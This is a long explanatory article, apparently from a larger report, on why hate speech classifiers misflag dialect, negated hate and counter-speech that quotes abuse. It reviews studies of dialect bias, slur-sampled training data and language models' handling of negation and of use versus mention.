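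None of this showed up on the ordinary test comments, where the original model ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one 96.0% of the time and the improved model did so 95.9% of the time.

### African American English

Shortcuts can also penalise a dialect. Some words that are friendly or neutral in African American English, a variety of English that many Black Americans speak, are rude or insulting elsewhere. In 2019, Perspective API gave "What's up, bro!" a toxicity score of 7%, but gave "Wussup" followed by the n-word a score of 90%. It scored "I saw him yesterday" at 6% and "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same thing in this dialect, at 95%.

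Sap and colleagues traced the problem to training data. In the 2017 Hatebase collection, they found a correlation of 0.42 between the estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English and the label "offensive". A neural classifier trained on that collection flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in the dialect as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English typical of white Americans. The pattern did not hold for the label "hate speech", where the error rate was 0.8% for African American English and 3.8% for English typical of white Americans. The effect on speakers of the dialect therefore depends heavily on how a platform treats posts labelled only "offensive".

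In *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias* (2022), Harris, Halevy and colleagues tested whether classifiers react to vocabulary or to grammar. They trained two BERT models, one on the Hatebase collection and the other on a larger set of tweets, and applied both to 50,000 tweets that were probably in African American English. In about 6,000 of these, they replaced swear words and slurs with milder words, for example the n-word with "man".

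| Share of the reworded tweets given each label (%) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Offensive" (Hatebase model) | 96.2 | 64.1 |
| "Hate" (Hatebase model) | 2.5 | 1.9 |
| "Abusive" (other model) | 67.8 | 51.0 |
| "Hate" (other model) | 27.9 | 5.5 |

Grammar made little difference. The Hatebase model classified 28.5% of all 50,000 tweets as offensive. For each of three typical grammatical features, such as "finna" or the habitual "be", it classified between 27.9% and 28.7% of the tweets containing that feature as offensive. A fourth feature occurred in too few tweets to say much about it.

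However, swear words do not explain everything, since the Hatebase model still called 64% of the reworded tweets offensive. The rewording sometimes left swearing in or changed the meaning, and it had worked in 78% of the 50 tweets the researchers checked. Nobody had labelled the tweets for hate either, so the figures are not false positive rates. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) also found that racial disparities tended to persist among tweets that contained the same keywords, possibly because of other vocabulary associated with the dialect. The paper suggests that the Hatebase search picked up too much African American English because its speakers used some of the search terms unusually often on Twitter.

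These studies describe models from 2022 or earlier, some of which are still in use. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a popular free model. Its average toxicity score was 1.8 times as high for African American English as for standard American English, and its average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high. The second ratio may exaggerate the practical difference, because a score can rise from 0.001 to 0.009 and still be far below the threshold for flagging text.

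### Slur searches also produce missed hate

A model that relies on slurs should also miss hate that contains none. Wong (2024), in *Sociocultural Considerations in Monitoring Anti-LGBTQ+ Content on Social Media*, compared two training sets for detecting hate against LGBTQ+ people. One contained tweets found by searching for slurs and other terms, labelled by crowd workers. The other contained comments on YouTube videos about LGBTQ+ topics, labelled by members of LGBTQ+ communities. Wong fine-tuned the same multilingual transformer on each set, and the two models did about equally well on held-out data, with a macro F1 of 0.83 for the Twitter model and 0.81 for the YouTube model.

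Wong then ran both models on tweets from 12 countries, posted between 2018 and 2023. The YouTube model flagged about 50 times as many as the slur-search model. The slurs that the slur-search model had learned to detect were rare in these tweets, perhaps because Twitter's rules discouraged them, so it flagged very little. Wong suspects that it flagged some tweets because it confused words such as "Mike" and "like" with a slur that shares letters with them.

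The tweets had no labels, so the comparison does not show which model was more accurate. The YouTube model may have flagged far too much, including posts that were merely religious. The training sets also came from different platforms, cultures and annotators, any of which could have contributed to the gap. But nearly equal scores on held-out data did not mean the models had learned to detect the same thing.

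### Do language models still react to words?

The newest general models no longer seem to treat the name of a group as a sign of hate. Wang and Song compared 96 harmless templates that differed only in the group named. DeepSeek's false positive rates for women and immigrants were no different from those for the other groups. The largest excess they report is 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), for GLM on sentences about Black people. By contrast, the BERT model trained on the Hatebase collection flagged most neutral sentences that named a group.

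One likely reason is that operators who prompt a general model don't fine-tune it on a dataset sampled using slurs. What the model classifies as hateful depends instead on its earlier training and the prompt, which creates different problems. When Wang and Song added a definition that lists sex but not immigration status, Hy4 still missed more hate against women than against other groups, and its excess miss rate for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. In 13 newly missed cases, the explanation Hy4 generated was that immigrants were not on the list.

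Specialised models have improved less. Sabadin and colleagues tested five freely available systems on two kinds of *HATECHECK* sentence. The 973 harmless sentences included negated hate, counter-speech, reclaimed slurs, swearing and neutral mentions of groups. About 140 others were hateful but contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The last column gives the chance that a system scores a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one. Guessing would score 50%.

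| System (English) | Harmless flagged (%) | Hateful missed (%) | Ranked correctly (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | 52.7 | 60.7 | 43 |
| Toxicity classifier (fine-tuned transformer) | 51.8 | 42.1 | 52 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 41.3 | 15.0 | 73 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 26.2 | 8.6 | 84 |
| PolyGuard, 7 billion parameters | 60.7 | 0.7 | 87 |

The word list did worse than guessing because it flagged harmless sentences more often than hateful ones. It caught hate largely through words such as "gay" and "black", which also caused many of its false positives. The fine-tuned transformer was hardly better, although it can represent word order.

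The three guard models separated the two kinds of sentence, but they flagged many harmless ones. A higher threshold might help PolyGuard considerably, since it ranks the sentences better than any of the others. Qwen3Guard's larger version made fewer errors of both kinds than the smaller one, which a change of threshold alone could not achieve. This is consistent with the finding that larger pretrained models handle exceptions better. All three scored well below individual human annotators, whose balanced accuracy on the same sentences was 99%.

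Sabadin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the guard models outside their intended task, which is to judge requests to a chatbot under a broad safety policy. Some of the false positives may therefore reflect a stricter policy rather than a reaction to words. All three researchers have ties to a company that sells detection based on behaviour instead of vocabulary, although anyone can rerun the tests on the same public data.

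More capable models did not help in every language. Averaged over nine of the eleven languages tested, the share of correct rankings rose from 65% for the small Qwen3Guard to 81% for the large one. In Arabic it rose only from 55% to 59%, and in Hindi written in Latin letters it stayed at 54%. The word list flagged no harmless sentences in that form of Hindi, but it also missed all the hate, because its Hindi entries are in another script. Its false positives alone would wrongly suggest that it worked best for Hindi speakers.

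### Three sources of error

A classifier can misread a harmless post because its training data had too few similar posts, because people mislabeled such posts, or because the text lacks context a reader would need to understand it. The remedy depends on the cause.

A lack of training examples is the easiest of these problems to fix, as the experiment with Wikipedia passages shows. Classifiers misread negated hate largely because they were trained on too few examples of it. Anyone can write thousands of sentences like "No [GROUP] deserves to die", and the correct label for them is clear.

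Wrong labels are harder to notice because the test data usually contains them too. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) found that in a well-known collection of tweets from 2016, tweets quoting a hateful tweet were also labelled as hate speech. About 30% of the collection's "hate" tweets contained "RT", which marks a retweet. Many of these users presumably agreed with what they retweeted, so 30% is not an estimate of wrongly labelled counter-speech. But a model trained on this data learns to classify quoted hate as hate speech, and correctly classifying a tweet that quotes hate to condemn it would lower the model's test score.

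According to *Hidden behind the obvious* (2022), using crowd workers instead of experts, or brief instructions instead of detailed ones, strengthens the link between offensive keywords and the label "abuse". In the slur-search dataset that Wong used, annotator agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.15, compared with 0.67 for the YouTube comments. Collecting more posts under the same instructions would repeat these errors. Better instructions and annotators who know the dialect or community can correct many of them.

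The third source of error, missing information, limits accuracy in a way that no collection of texts can fix. Suppose that people post "Happy birthday to my favourite [SLUR]" 1,000 times, 700 as members of the group who mean it affectionately and 300 as outsiders who mean it as an insult. A classifier that has only the text must treat all 1,000 posts alike, so it can either flag them all and be wrong 700 times or flag none and be wrong 300 times. In general, if a share *q* of the posts with identical wording is harmless, the error rate on them is at least the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. Even if the classifier correctly gave each post a 0.3 probability of being an insult, its decision would still be wrong for at least 300 of them.

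Better labelling can expose the limits of a classifier that is given only text. Sap and colleagues asked crowd workers about 1,351 tweets, with five answers for each. Without further information, workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers. This fell to 33.1% when the researchers told them the likely dialect, and to 30.1% when they were asked to consider the author's likely race. The workers may partly have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, but they also had information that was not in the words alone. If annotators learn who wrote each post and label it accordingly, identical texts will sometimes receive opposite labels. A model given only the text cannot reproduce those labels, however many of them it trains on.

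## Why is a negated hateful statement hard to classify?

Much of the trouble classifiers have with negated hate comes from a shortage of training examples, but negation is also complicated in itself. According to *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026), understanding a negated sentence takes at least two steps: finding the negating expression and working out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. Both steps are easy in "[GROUP] are not scum" but harder in other sentences, and sometimes a reader must also work out why the writer is denying anything.

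### What a reader has to work out

English has many ways to negate. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) compiles 214 negation cues, most of which are words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "unable" and "careless". The rest include determiners like "no", verbs like "deny" and "forbid", and phrases like "no longer". The verb "stop" is a less reliable sign that a statement rejects hate. "Stop calling [GROUP] disgusting" rejects an insult, but "Stop [GROUP] from moving here" calls for keeping people out. Some insults also contain a negation, like the suffix in "worthless", so "[GROUP] are not worthless" has two.

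The scope of a negation determines how much the writer is denying. "Not all [GROUP] are criminals" denies only that every one of them is, so someone who thinks most of them are could still write it. "All [GROUP] are not criminals" can mean the same thing or that none of them are. The proverb "All that glitters is not gold" has the weaker meaning, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) notes that grammarians have often condemned it for that. The negation may also be in a part of the sentence where it doesn't affect the insult, as in "[GROUP] who do not work are scum". Lee and colleagues (2025) call this local negation in *Thunder-NUBench* and warn that it may mislead a model that only looks for words like "not".

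Within the scope of a negation, one part is usually the focus, meaning the part the writer is denying. "[GROUP] didn't burn down the school" could mean that someone else did it, or that they burned down a different building. Speakers mark the difference with stress, which most written posts lack. Focus can also turn a denial into an accusation. Tan and Blanco point out that a reader infers from "John wasn't famous prior to his TV appearance" that the appearance made John famous. In the same way, "[GROUP] weren't a problem here before 2015" implies that they are a problem now.

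Readers also sometimes apply a negation to a later part of the sentence. "I don't think [GROUP] belong here" literally reports only the lack of a belief, but almost everyone takes it to mean "I think [GROUP] don't belong here". Linguists call this neg-raising. For the same reason, readers take "I don't think [GROUP] are scum" as a rejection of the insult rather than a statement of indecision.

Two negations sometimes cancel out. "Nobody can deny that [GROUP] are scum" is as hateful as the plain insult. But "[GROUP] ain't done nothing wrong" means that the group has done nothing wrong, because in African American English and many other varieties a single negation can appear on several words. A program that cancelled negations in pairs would classify this defence as an accusation. People also misread multiple negations. Most readers take "No head injury is too trivial to ignore" as advice to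 look after every head injury, although it literally means the opposite.

Finally, a writer may be objecting to a word instead of denying a fact. The linguist Laurence Horn described this use in 1985 and called it metalinguistic negation. Someone who says "We don't like coffee, we love it" does like coffee but finds the word "like" too weak. *Metalinguistic negation and echoic use* paraphrases such a negation as "I object to U", where U is something a person has said. Both of the following sentences have this form:

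- "They're not [SLUR]s, they're my neighbours."
- "[GROUP] aren't annoying, they're vermin."

In the first statement the speaker rejects a slur, but in the second the speaker rejects "annoying" as too mild, so a classifier that treated "aren't" as a sign of harmlessness would misclassify the second.

### Negation that leaves or creates hate

"[GROUP] lives do not matter" is hateful only because of the negation. Röttger and colleagues tested detection models on such sentences, as well as on negated hate, because earlier researchers had found that negation was an effective way to mislead these models. *Learning from the Worst* (2020), a dataset of deliberately difficult examples, also contrasts negated statements that are hateful with harmless denials that a group has some attribute, such as a love of money.

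The negation in "I don't hate [GROUP], but they should all be sent home" is easy to interpret. It applies only to the words before "but", and the demand that follows would be just as hostile without them. "I'm not saying [GROUP] are thieves, but count your change" is harder to classify because the insult is inside the denial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people typically use negation to deny something that someone relevant has said or at least considered. An unprompted denial that a group steals therefore suggests that there was a reason to raise the question. A moderator could reasonably remove this post, even though the writer hasn't literally accused anyone.

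### Why adding up word weights cannot work

The linear model described earlier adds the weights of a post's words to a constant. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags the post if the sum is above zero. No weight for "not" lets the model handle negation correctly, however much data it is trained on.

Suppose four sentences all name the same group. Let *b* be the constant plus the weight of the group's name, *a* the total weight of "lives matter", *d* that of "deserve to die" and *n* that of "do not".

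| Sentence | Correct label | What the label requires |
|---|---|---|
| "[GROUP] lives matter" | Harmless | *b* + *a* < 0 |
| "[GROUP] lives do not matter" | Hateful | *b* + *a* + *n* > 0 |
| "[GROUP] deserve to die" | Hateful | *b* + *d* > 0 |
| "[GROUP] do not deserve to die" | Harmless | *b* + *d* + *n* < 0 |

Adding the two middle lines gives 2*b* + *a* + *d* + *n* > 0. Adding the top and bottom lines gives 2*b* + *a* + *d* + *n* < 0. They cannot both be true, so every set of weights misclassifies at least one of the four sentences.

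The two harmless sentences together contain exactly the same words as the two hateful ones, so any method that adds up word weights must give the two pairs the same total. But correct labels require one total to be higher than the other. Moving the threshold from 0 to some other number *t* doesn't help, since one total would then have to be above 2*t* and the other below it. More data doesn't help either, because the proof holds however the weights are chosen. A model trained on ordinary posts will tend to get the rarest of the four sentences wrong, since that adds least to its training error.

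### What phrases repair

The obvious fix is to give some pairs of neighbouring words their own weights. Suppose the constant is −1, "deserve to die" and "not matter" each have a weight of 3, "not deserve" has −4 and everything else has 0. The four sentences in the table then have sums of −1, 2, 2 and −2, and all four labels are correct.

This works only when the words are next to each other. "[GROUP] lives do not really matter" has a sum of −1, so the model misses it. "Nobody can say that [GROUP] do not deserve to die" is also hateful, but it contains the pair "not deserve" and has a sum of −2.

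Longer phrases solve some of these cases but soon become too numerous. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 100 million pairs and a trillion three-word phrases, and no training set contains more than a tiny fraction of them. A phrase that never occurred in training has no learned weight. The proof also still applies when the negation is far enough from the words it negates. In "It is not true, whatever the people in this town may tell you, that [GROUP] lives matter", no phrase of up to ten words includes both "not" and "matter". The phrases containing "not" and those containing "lives matter" therefore contribute to the sum separately, and the same four inequalities contradict each other.

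A designer could instead give weights to pairs of words that occur anywhere in the same sentence. But these two sentences consist of the same words:

- "[GROUP] do not work and deserve to die."
- "[GROUP] work and do not deserve to die."

A classifier that ignores word order must give them the same score.

The proof doesn't apply to neural networks because they do more than add up word scores. The effect of one word can depend on another, so "not" can raise the hate score of a sentence about lives mattering and lower that of a sentence about deserving to die. A transformer can also take word order into account and link words that are far apart. Researchers have studied whether trained models do this reliably, but mostly outside hate speech.

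### From BERT to language models

In an early test in 2020, Allyson Ettinger had BERT fill in the missing word in sentences such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", and found that it mostly disregarded the negation. Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze found much the same that year with pairs like "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___". One likely cause, described by So and colleagues, is that models like BERT learn what words mean from the words around them, and "good" and "not good" appear in very similar contexts.

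Fill-in-the-blank tests show what a model has learned from ordinary text, but a classifier gets further training, and how much this helps depends on the test. Tan and Blanco report that BERT and its relative RoBERTa score above 99% on several parts of two negation benchmarks after fine-tuning on the matching training data. On CondaQA, which asks questions about passages containing many kinds of negation, a fine-tuned BERT-large answered 46.8% of the questions correctly. The questions come in groups about slightly altered versions of a passage, and the model got every question right in only 2.2% of the groups.

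*This is not a Dataset* (2023) found a similar limit in the open language models of its time. Its dataset contains about 400,000 true or false sentences about common knowledge, two thirds of them with some form of negation. The models handled affirmative sentences well but struggled with negative ones. Fine-tuning raised their scores, but the improvement did not carry over well to other negations. A hate speech classifier fine-tuned on thousands of sentences like "No [GROUP] deserves to die" may therefore still misread "I have yet to meet a [GROUP] who deserves to die".

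Variety in the training data may help. Tan and Blanco trained BERT-large further on Wikipedia to predict whether the next sentence would contain a negation. Its CondaQA score rose slightly, to 48.3% when the negations were single words such as "not" and to 50.1% when they were words such as "unable".

### Current models

Language models still make mistakes with negation in 2026. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim et al., 2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated versions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", which any other city would answer correctly. When a model had answered the original question correctly, it often gave the same answer to the negated one. Claude Sonnet 5 did so 39.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Luna 52.0%, and the six open models between 37.4% and 71.1%.

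These figures probably overstate the problem for moderation. Hardly anyone wants to know what is not the capital of Spain, so a model might answer as if the "not" were a mistake. The model also has to produce an alternative answer, whereas a hate speech classifier only has to choose between two labels.

Yoon and colleagues found that inside Gemma 3, an open model from Google, a negation weakens the retrieval of the original answer and strengthens other candidates of the same type, such as other cities. One component normally draws heavily on the word "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid". In successful cases, the negation cut the share of the component's attention that went to such words from 36.3% to 8.6%. When the model repeated its original answer, the share fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. The negation had an effect in both cases, but in the failures it was too weak. Failures were also more common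 when the model had been more confident of its original answer.

If hate speech classification works in a similar way, the harmless sentences most likely to be misclassified would be those that negate the most extreme claims, because the words in those claims are most strongly linked to hate. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, but they showed that training can strengthen the effect. After training on one type of question, Gemma changed its answer in 96.6% of cases of that type, up from 58.1%, and in 85.0% of cases from five other benchmarks, up from 46.9%. This training generalised much better than *This is not a Dataset* had found three years earlier.

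Some apparent failures with negation come from giving the same answer whatever the wording. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models whether they agreed with proposals about moral dilemmas, worded either as "They should" or as "They should not". Four small open models seemed to approve of the action 24% of the time with the first wording and 77% with the second, where the study counted disagreement as approval. The models therefore disagreed about three quarters of the time with both wordings, which points more to a tendency to disagree than to a misreading of "not". Commercial models were mostly more stable.

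Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, found strong preferences for "yes" or "no" in most of 29 models, mainly open ones. They scored each model by its accuracy on questions where "yes" was correct or on those where "no" was, whichever was lower, and only nine models beat chance. Accuracy also differed by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, depending on whether they used a word like "incorrect" or the phrase "not correct". *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related bias in models that judge whether a text is made up. When researchers negated the texts, the models chose "hallucinated" 21.0% more often and "faithful" 74.8% less often.

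An operator who prompts a language model to moderate posts can avoid part of this problem by asking "Is this post hateful?" rather than "Is it incorrect that this post is harmless?" The posts will still contain negations, and a model's bias toward one label will still distort its score on negated hate.

*Thunder-KoNUBench* (Jung, So and colleagues) tested 47 language models in Korean and found that negation lowered their performance, as it does in English.

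Even so, current models do well on the simple sentences in *HATECHECK*. Wang and Song do not report a separate score for negated hate, but DeepSeek made so few errors on harmless texts that it must have labelled more than half of the negated hate correctly, and probably much more. Deciding whether a nine-word sentence attacks a group is much easier than the tasks in most negation benchmarks.

### Misunderstanding negation or flagging the post anyway

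A model may flag "No [GROUP] deserves to die" because the "no" has too little effect on its output. It may also represent the meaning correctly but flag the post anyway, because its training or instructions lead it to flag any mention of killing members of a group. More examples of negation would help with the first problem but do little about the second, which needs a clearer policy or a model that follows the policy more closely.

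*Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (2026) gives evidence of the second problem, although not for negation specifically. Under one of its criteria, a text is unsafe only if it contains explicit, usable instructions for something harmful. Models also flagged texts that only asked for such instructions or referred to them. The paper attributes this to models sometimes relying on broad safety heuristics instead of the criterion they were given.

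If a classifier returns scores, a tester can tell the problems apart by comparing the scores for a sentence and its negation. Suppose "[GROUP] deserve to die" scores 0.98. If "No [GROUP] deserves to die" scores 0.97, the negation has almost no effect. Only a threshold between 0.97 and 0.98 would separate the two, and one that high would probably miss a lot of other hate. If the negated sentence scores 0.60, the classifier responds to the negation, and a threshold of 0.7 would label both correctly.

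A tester can ask a language model separately what the sentence means and whether it breaks the policy. If the model paraphrases the sentence correctly but still flags it, it has a problem with the policy rather than with negation. A model's stated reasons for its label are weaker evidence. Wang and Song caution that such explanations often differ from the process that produced the answer, so a reason that mentions the negation does not prove that the negation influenced the label.

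*HATECHECK* results alone can't settle which problem a model has, because they record only the label.

### How much does it matter in practice?

Negation is common. Tan and Blanco cite estimates that over a quarter of English sentences in books and conversations contain one. But few of those sentences negate a hateful claim, and a classifier can fail badly on a rare kind of post without making many mistakes overall. The share of false positives that negated hate causes is

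(number of negated-hate posts × share of them flagged) ÷ (all false positives).

Raising the threshold removes the borderline mistakes first and leaves the confident ones. Suppose that five of the harmless posts among the invented 10,000 in the table of thresholds are negated hate, and that the classifier scores four of them above 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, those four make up less than 1% of the 490 false positives. At 0.9, they make up 20% of the remaining 20. Negated hate may therefore matter more to a platform that removes posts automatically at a high threshold than to one that sends many doubtful posts to moderators.

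Functional tests can't supply the first number in the formula, because their writers decide how many sentences of each kind to include. A better way to estimate it is to sort a classifier's false positives on real comments by cause, as the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues did for commercial services.

Missed hate could be the more serious error. Anyone who knows that a classifier relies on offensive words can avoid them by writing "[GROUP] are not people" or "[GROUP] lives do not matter". Hateful negation can become more common once people learn that classifiers miss it, while people have no similar reason to write more harmless negated hate.

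Negated hate is also probably more common in chatbot answers than on social media, because users ask chatbots whether stereotypes are true. A good answer often has to repeat the stereotype to reject it. *DART* (2026) describes a method for training language models to handle questions about group differences. In a set of answers chosen because their hate scores had risen the most, a hate detector flagged 28.4% before the training and 68.4% after it, even though the new answers scored lower for toxicity and were more often appropriate. When another model rewrote the answers to sound less like hate, the detector still flagged 46.2%. *DART* concludes that an answer cannot always avoid these flags if it has to name the group or the harmful claim.

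On social media, people who negate a hateful claim are often replying to someone who made it, so *Learning from the Worst* classes such denials as a form of counter-speech. Someone sorting a platform's errors by cause could file "[GROUP] are not scum" under either negation or counter-speech, so a low figure for negation may partly reflect a choice to file such replies under counter-speech.

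## Why is counter-speech that quotes abuse taken for abuse?

When someone answers "[GROUP] are scum" with "[GROUP] are not scum", the word "not" marks the disagreement. A lot of counter-speech instead leaves the insult unchanged and condemns it in the surrounding words, as in "Whoever wrote '[GROUP] are scum' should be ashamed".

### Repeating words without asserting them

"Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas" to talk about fruit, while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it to talk about the word. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) start from this pair and focus on two kinds of mention that are common in counter-speech. People talk about a word as a word ("Don't say [SLUR] in front of my kids"), and they attribute words to someone else.

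Reported speech attributes words to someone else. Direct speech ("He said, '[GROUP] are scum'") claims to reproduce the original wording. Indirect speech ("He said that [GROUP] are scum") gives only the content, possibly in the reporter's own words. A reader of "He said the [SLUR]s are moving in" therefore can't tell whether the slur came from the original speaker or the reporter. Neither form shows whether the reporter agrees. "My grandfather always said [GROUP] are scum, and he was right" is a correctly attributed report and also hate speech. A classifier has to detect both the mention and the writer's attitude to it.

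Sometimes people repeat a thought without any sign that they are repeating it. In 1981 Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson proposed that irony works this way. Someone who says "Lovely weather" in a downpour is echoing what a forecaster or a hopeful friend might have said, to show how wrong it was. They later called this echoic use, because the speaker may repeat only a thought and not anyone's exact words. "Oh sure, [GROUP] are the reason you lost your job" is an echo of this kind, but read literally, it accuses the group.

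### What online text leaves out

Quotation marks would help, but people, even experts, often omit them in informal writing. Gligorić and colleagues' hate speech test uses replies written by people with expertise in countering hate, and the reported percentages imply that only about seven of the 90 replies contained quotation marks. Quotation marks can also express contempt, as in "These 'refugees' all have new phones", so a rule that treated quoted words as harmless would sometimes be wrong.

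Sarcasm can reverse the stance of a reply without changing any of the offensive words in it. Albanyan and Blanco (2022), in *Pinpointing Fine-Grained Relationships between Hateful Tweets and Replies*, trained models to decide whether a reply on Twitter opposed the hateful tweet above it. Of the 100 mistakes they examined from their best model, 32 involved sarcasm, irony or some other implicit meaning, and 12 involved a picture or video with information that the text lacked.

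The classifier's input often also lacks the post that a reply answers. In Gligorić and colleagues' data, one expert reply asks what the other person means by "being forced fed" and adds that the writer has seen nothing like it. The reply is merely puzzling without the original post, which complained about schools forcing Islam on children.

Researchers noticed these errors before language models became common. In a 2018 analysis of toxic comment classifiers, van Aken and colleagues listed mentions of toxic phrases as one class of false positives, such as a Wikipedia editor's note saying, in effect, "I deleted the '[GROUP] are dumb' comment". Writing about French tweets in 2020, Chiril and colleagues argued that a detector should separate sexist messages from women's accounts of sexism they had experienced, because the two can contain the same sexist sentence.

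### A test with expert replies

Gligorić and colleagues built the most direct test of whether confusing mention with use leads to wrong flags. From existing collections, they took hateful statements and false claims about vaccines and other topics, each paired with a reply. In one pair, for example, a person writes that Jews are born greedy, and the reply traces that charge to medieval stereotypes. Across all 1,826 pairs, the longest run of text shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Two annotators checked 160 of the texts and found no mentions among the original statements and no uses among the replies.

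The models then did two tasks. In the first, they were given definitions of use and mention and had to identify which one a text contained. In the second, they were given a definition of hateful content and had to classify the text as hateful or not, with no guidance about quotation. The table gives the results for hate speech.

| System | Replies where it took mention for use (%) | Replies flagged as hate (%) | Hateful statements missed (%) |
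|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT trained on ToxiGen | not tested | 24.4 | 77.8 |
| Perspective API, identity attack | not tested | 21.1 | 33.3 |
| RoBERTa hate speech model | not tested | 17.8 | 26.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 18.0 | 25.6 | 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 6.8 | 11.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | 20.0 | 8.9 | 20.0 |

HateBERT flagged 24.4% of the replies and 22.2% of the hateful statements, so it did not separate the two. GPT-4 had the lowest average error on the second task, but the test can't show whether it is better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4's 8.9% is eight replies out of 90, with a reported margin of 5.0 points either way, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's 11.1% has a margin of 6.1 points.

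The first two columns rank the models differently. In the first task, GPT-4 mistook mention for use in 18 of the 90 replies, three times as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo, but it flagged slightly fewer replies in the second. GPT-4 must therefore have left at least ten of those 18 replies unflagged. A model can apparently mistake mention for use when asked about it in the abstract and still classify the reply as harmless. Its classification may, for instance, depend on the reply's overall argument.

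Gligorić and colleagues conclude that misjudging a mention leads a model to wrongly flag the reply that contains it. When they combined hate speech with misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of the replies whose mentions it had misjudged and 4.5% of the others, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. Most of this evidence comes from misinformation. For hate speech alone, the figures were 12.5% and 6.9%, and chance would produce a gap at least that large more than a third of the time (p = 0.37). The link is much clearer for GPT-3.5 Instruct, at 53.1% and 10.3%. Even there, some replies may be difficult for reasons that contribute to both errors.

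GPT-4 flagged 28.6% of the replies that contained quotation marks (two of seven) and 7.2% of those that didn't (six of 83). This is surprising, because quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to recognise. Gligorić and colleagues suggest that people who quote word for word tend to repeat harsher language, which is plausible. The sample is small, but the pattern may well be real, because it also appeared in the larger misinformation set, where GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of replies with quotation marks and 9.8% of those without.

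Errors also depended on which group the reply defended. GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of replies about Jews, 4.8% of those about Muslims, 1.2% of those about women and 0.8% of those about migrants. These rates must come from a larger set than the 90 replies, because no count out of 90 or fewer gives 12.15%, the unrounded figure for Jews. Some of the variation probably reflects how readily a model flags anything about a given group. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which showed a similar pattern, caught 98% of the hateful statements about Jews but only 54% of those about migrants. This can't explain all the variation, because GPT-3.5 Turbo also caught 96% of the hateful statements about disabled people but flagged only 4% of the replies defending them.

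### Teaching the distinction in the prompt

Gligorić and colleagues then tried to reduce the errors by changing the prompt. One version added an instruction that text which quotes or paraphrases hate to oppose it is not hateful. Another added five labelled examples, three hateful statements and two replies that repeated such statements to reject them. The full version combined the instruction and the examples with definitions of use and mention. It also told the model to reason step by step, and each example first identified the hateful language as used or mentioned, then gave a label.

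With GPT-4, the instruction alone cut the share of counter-speech flagged as hate from 8.9% to 5.4%, and the examples alone cut it to 5.0%. The full version cut it to 1.55%, while the share of hateful statements detected fell from 80.0% to 77.6%.

These percentages look more precise than they are. No whole number of replies out of 90 equals 1.55%. That figure is 8.89% reduced by 82.61%, and the reduction matches a fall from 23 wrong flags to four, presumably in a different set. The change in detection matches a fall from 67 correct flags to 65. The drop in wrong flags is large enough to take seriously, but a difference of two hateful statements is too small to reliably estimate the loss in detection.

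If the figures are roughly right, the longer prompt prevents 7.3 wrong flags per 100 pieces of counter-speech but misses 2.4 more of every 100 hateful posts. If both errors are equally bad, the prompt reduces the total number of errors as long as there are fewer than about three hateful posts for each piece of counter-speech of this kind. In Albanyan and Blanco's corpus, 20% of the replies to hateful tweets opposed them and about 18% added more hate, so the prompt would help there. If replies that merely agree with the hateful tweet also count as hate, as Albanyan and Blanco suggest, hateful replies outnumber opposing ones by four to one and the prompt would slightly increase the total.

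A weaker model lost more correct flags on a harder task. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, the full prompt removed 73% of the wrong flags on replies to misinformation, but also 27% of the correct ones. The model apparently began to treat many posts that made false claims as if they only mentioned them. An operator who adopts such a prompt should therefore measure missed hate as well as false positives.

Both harmless examples in the prompt state their disapproval outright. One calls the hateful claim "incredibly ignorant" and says that such discrimination has no place in the world. The expert replies in the test often do the same. The prompt may be less helpful to people who answer with a joke or a single word.

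### Newer models and real posts

GPT-4 is now several generations old, and nobody seems to have published a rerun of this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The *HATECHECK* results suggest that current models are much better at handling quotations that the writer openly condemns.

The closest newer test is in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, generated pairs of sentences with the same slur but opposite labels. In their main example, a sentence meaning "She was called [SLUR]" is misogynistic and one meaning "Calling a woman [SLUR] is wrong" is not. They count a pair as correct only if the model labels both sentences correctly. The rule is useful because a model that flags every slur gets half of the sentences right but none of the pairs.

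The best of five simple classifiers, trained only on sentences of these two types with the slurs masked, got 82% of 72 pairs right, and all its errors were missed abuse. When the training data also included other kinds of misogynistic and harmless sentences, the best overall classifier labelled only 68% of the counter-speech correctly. The words that distinguished condemnation from abuse in the narrow task were evidently less reliable in the broader one.

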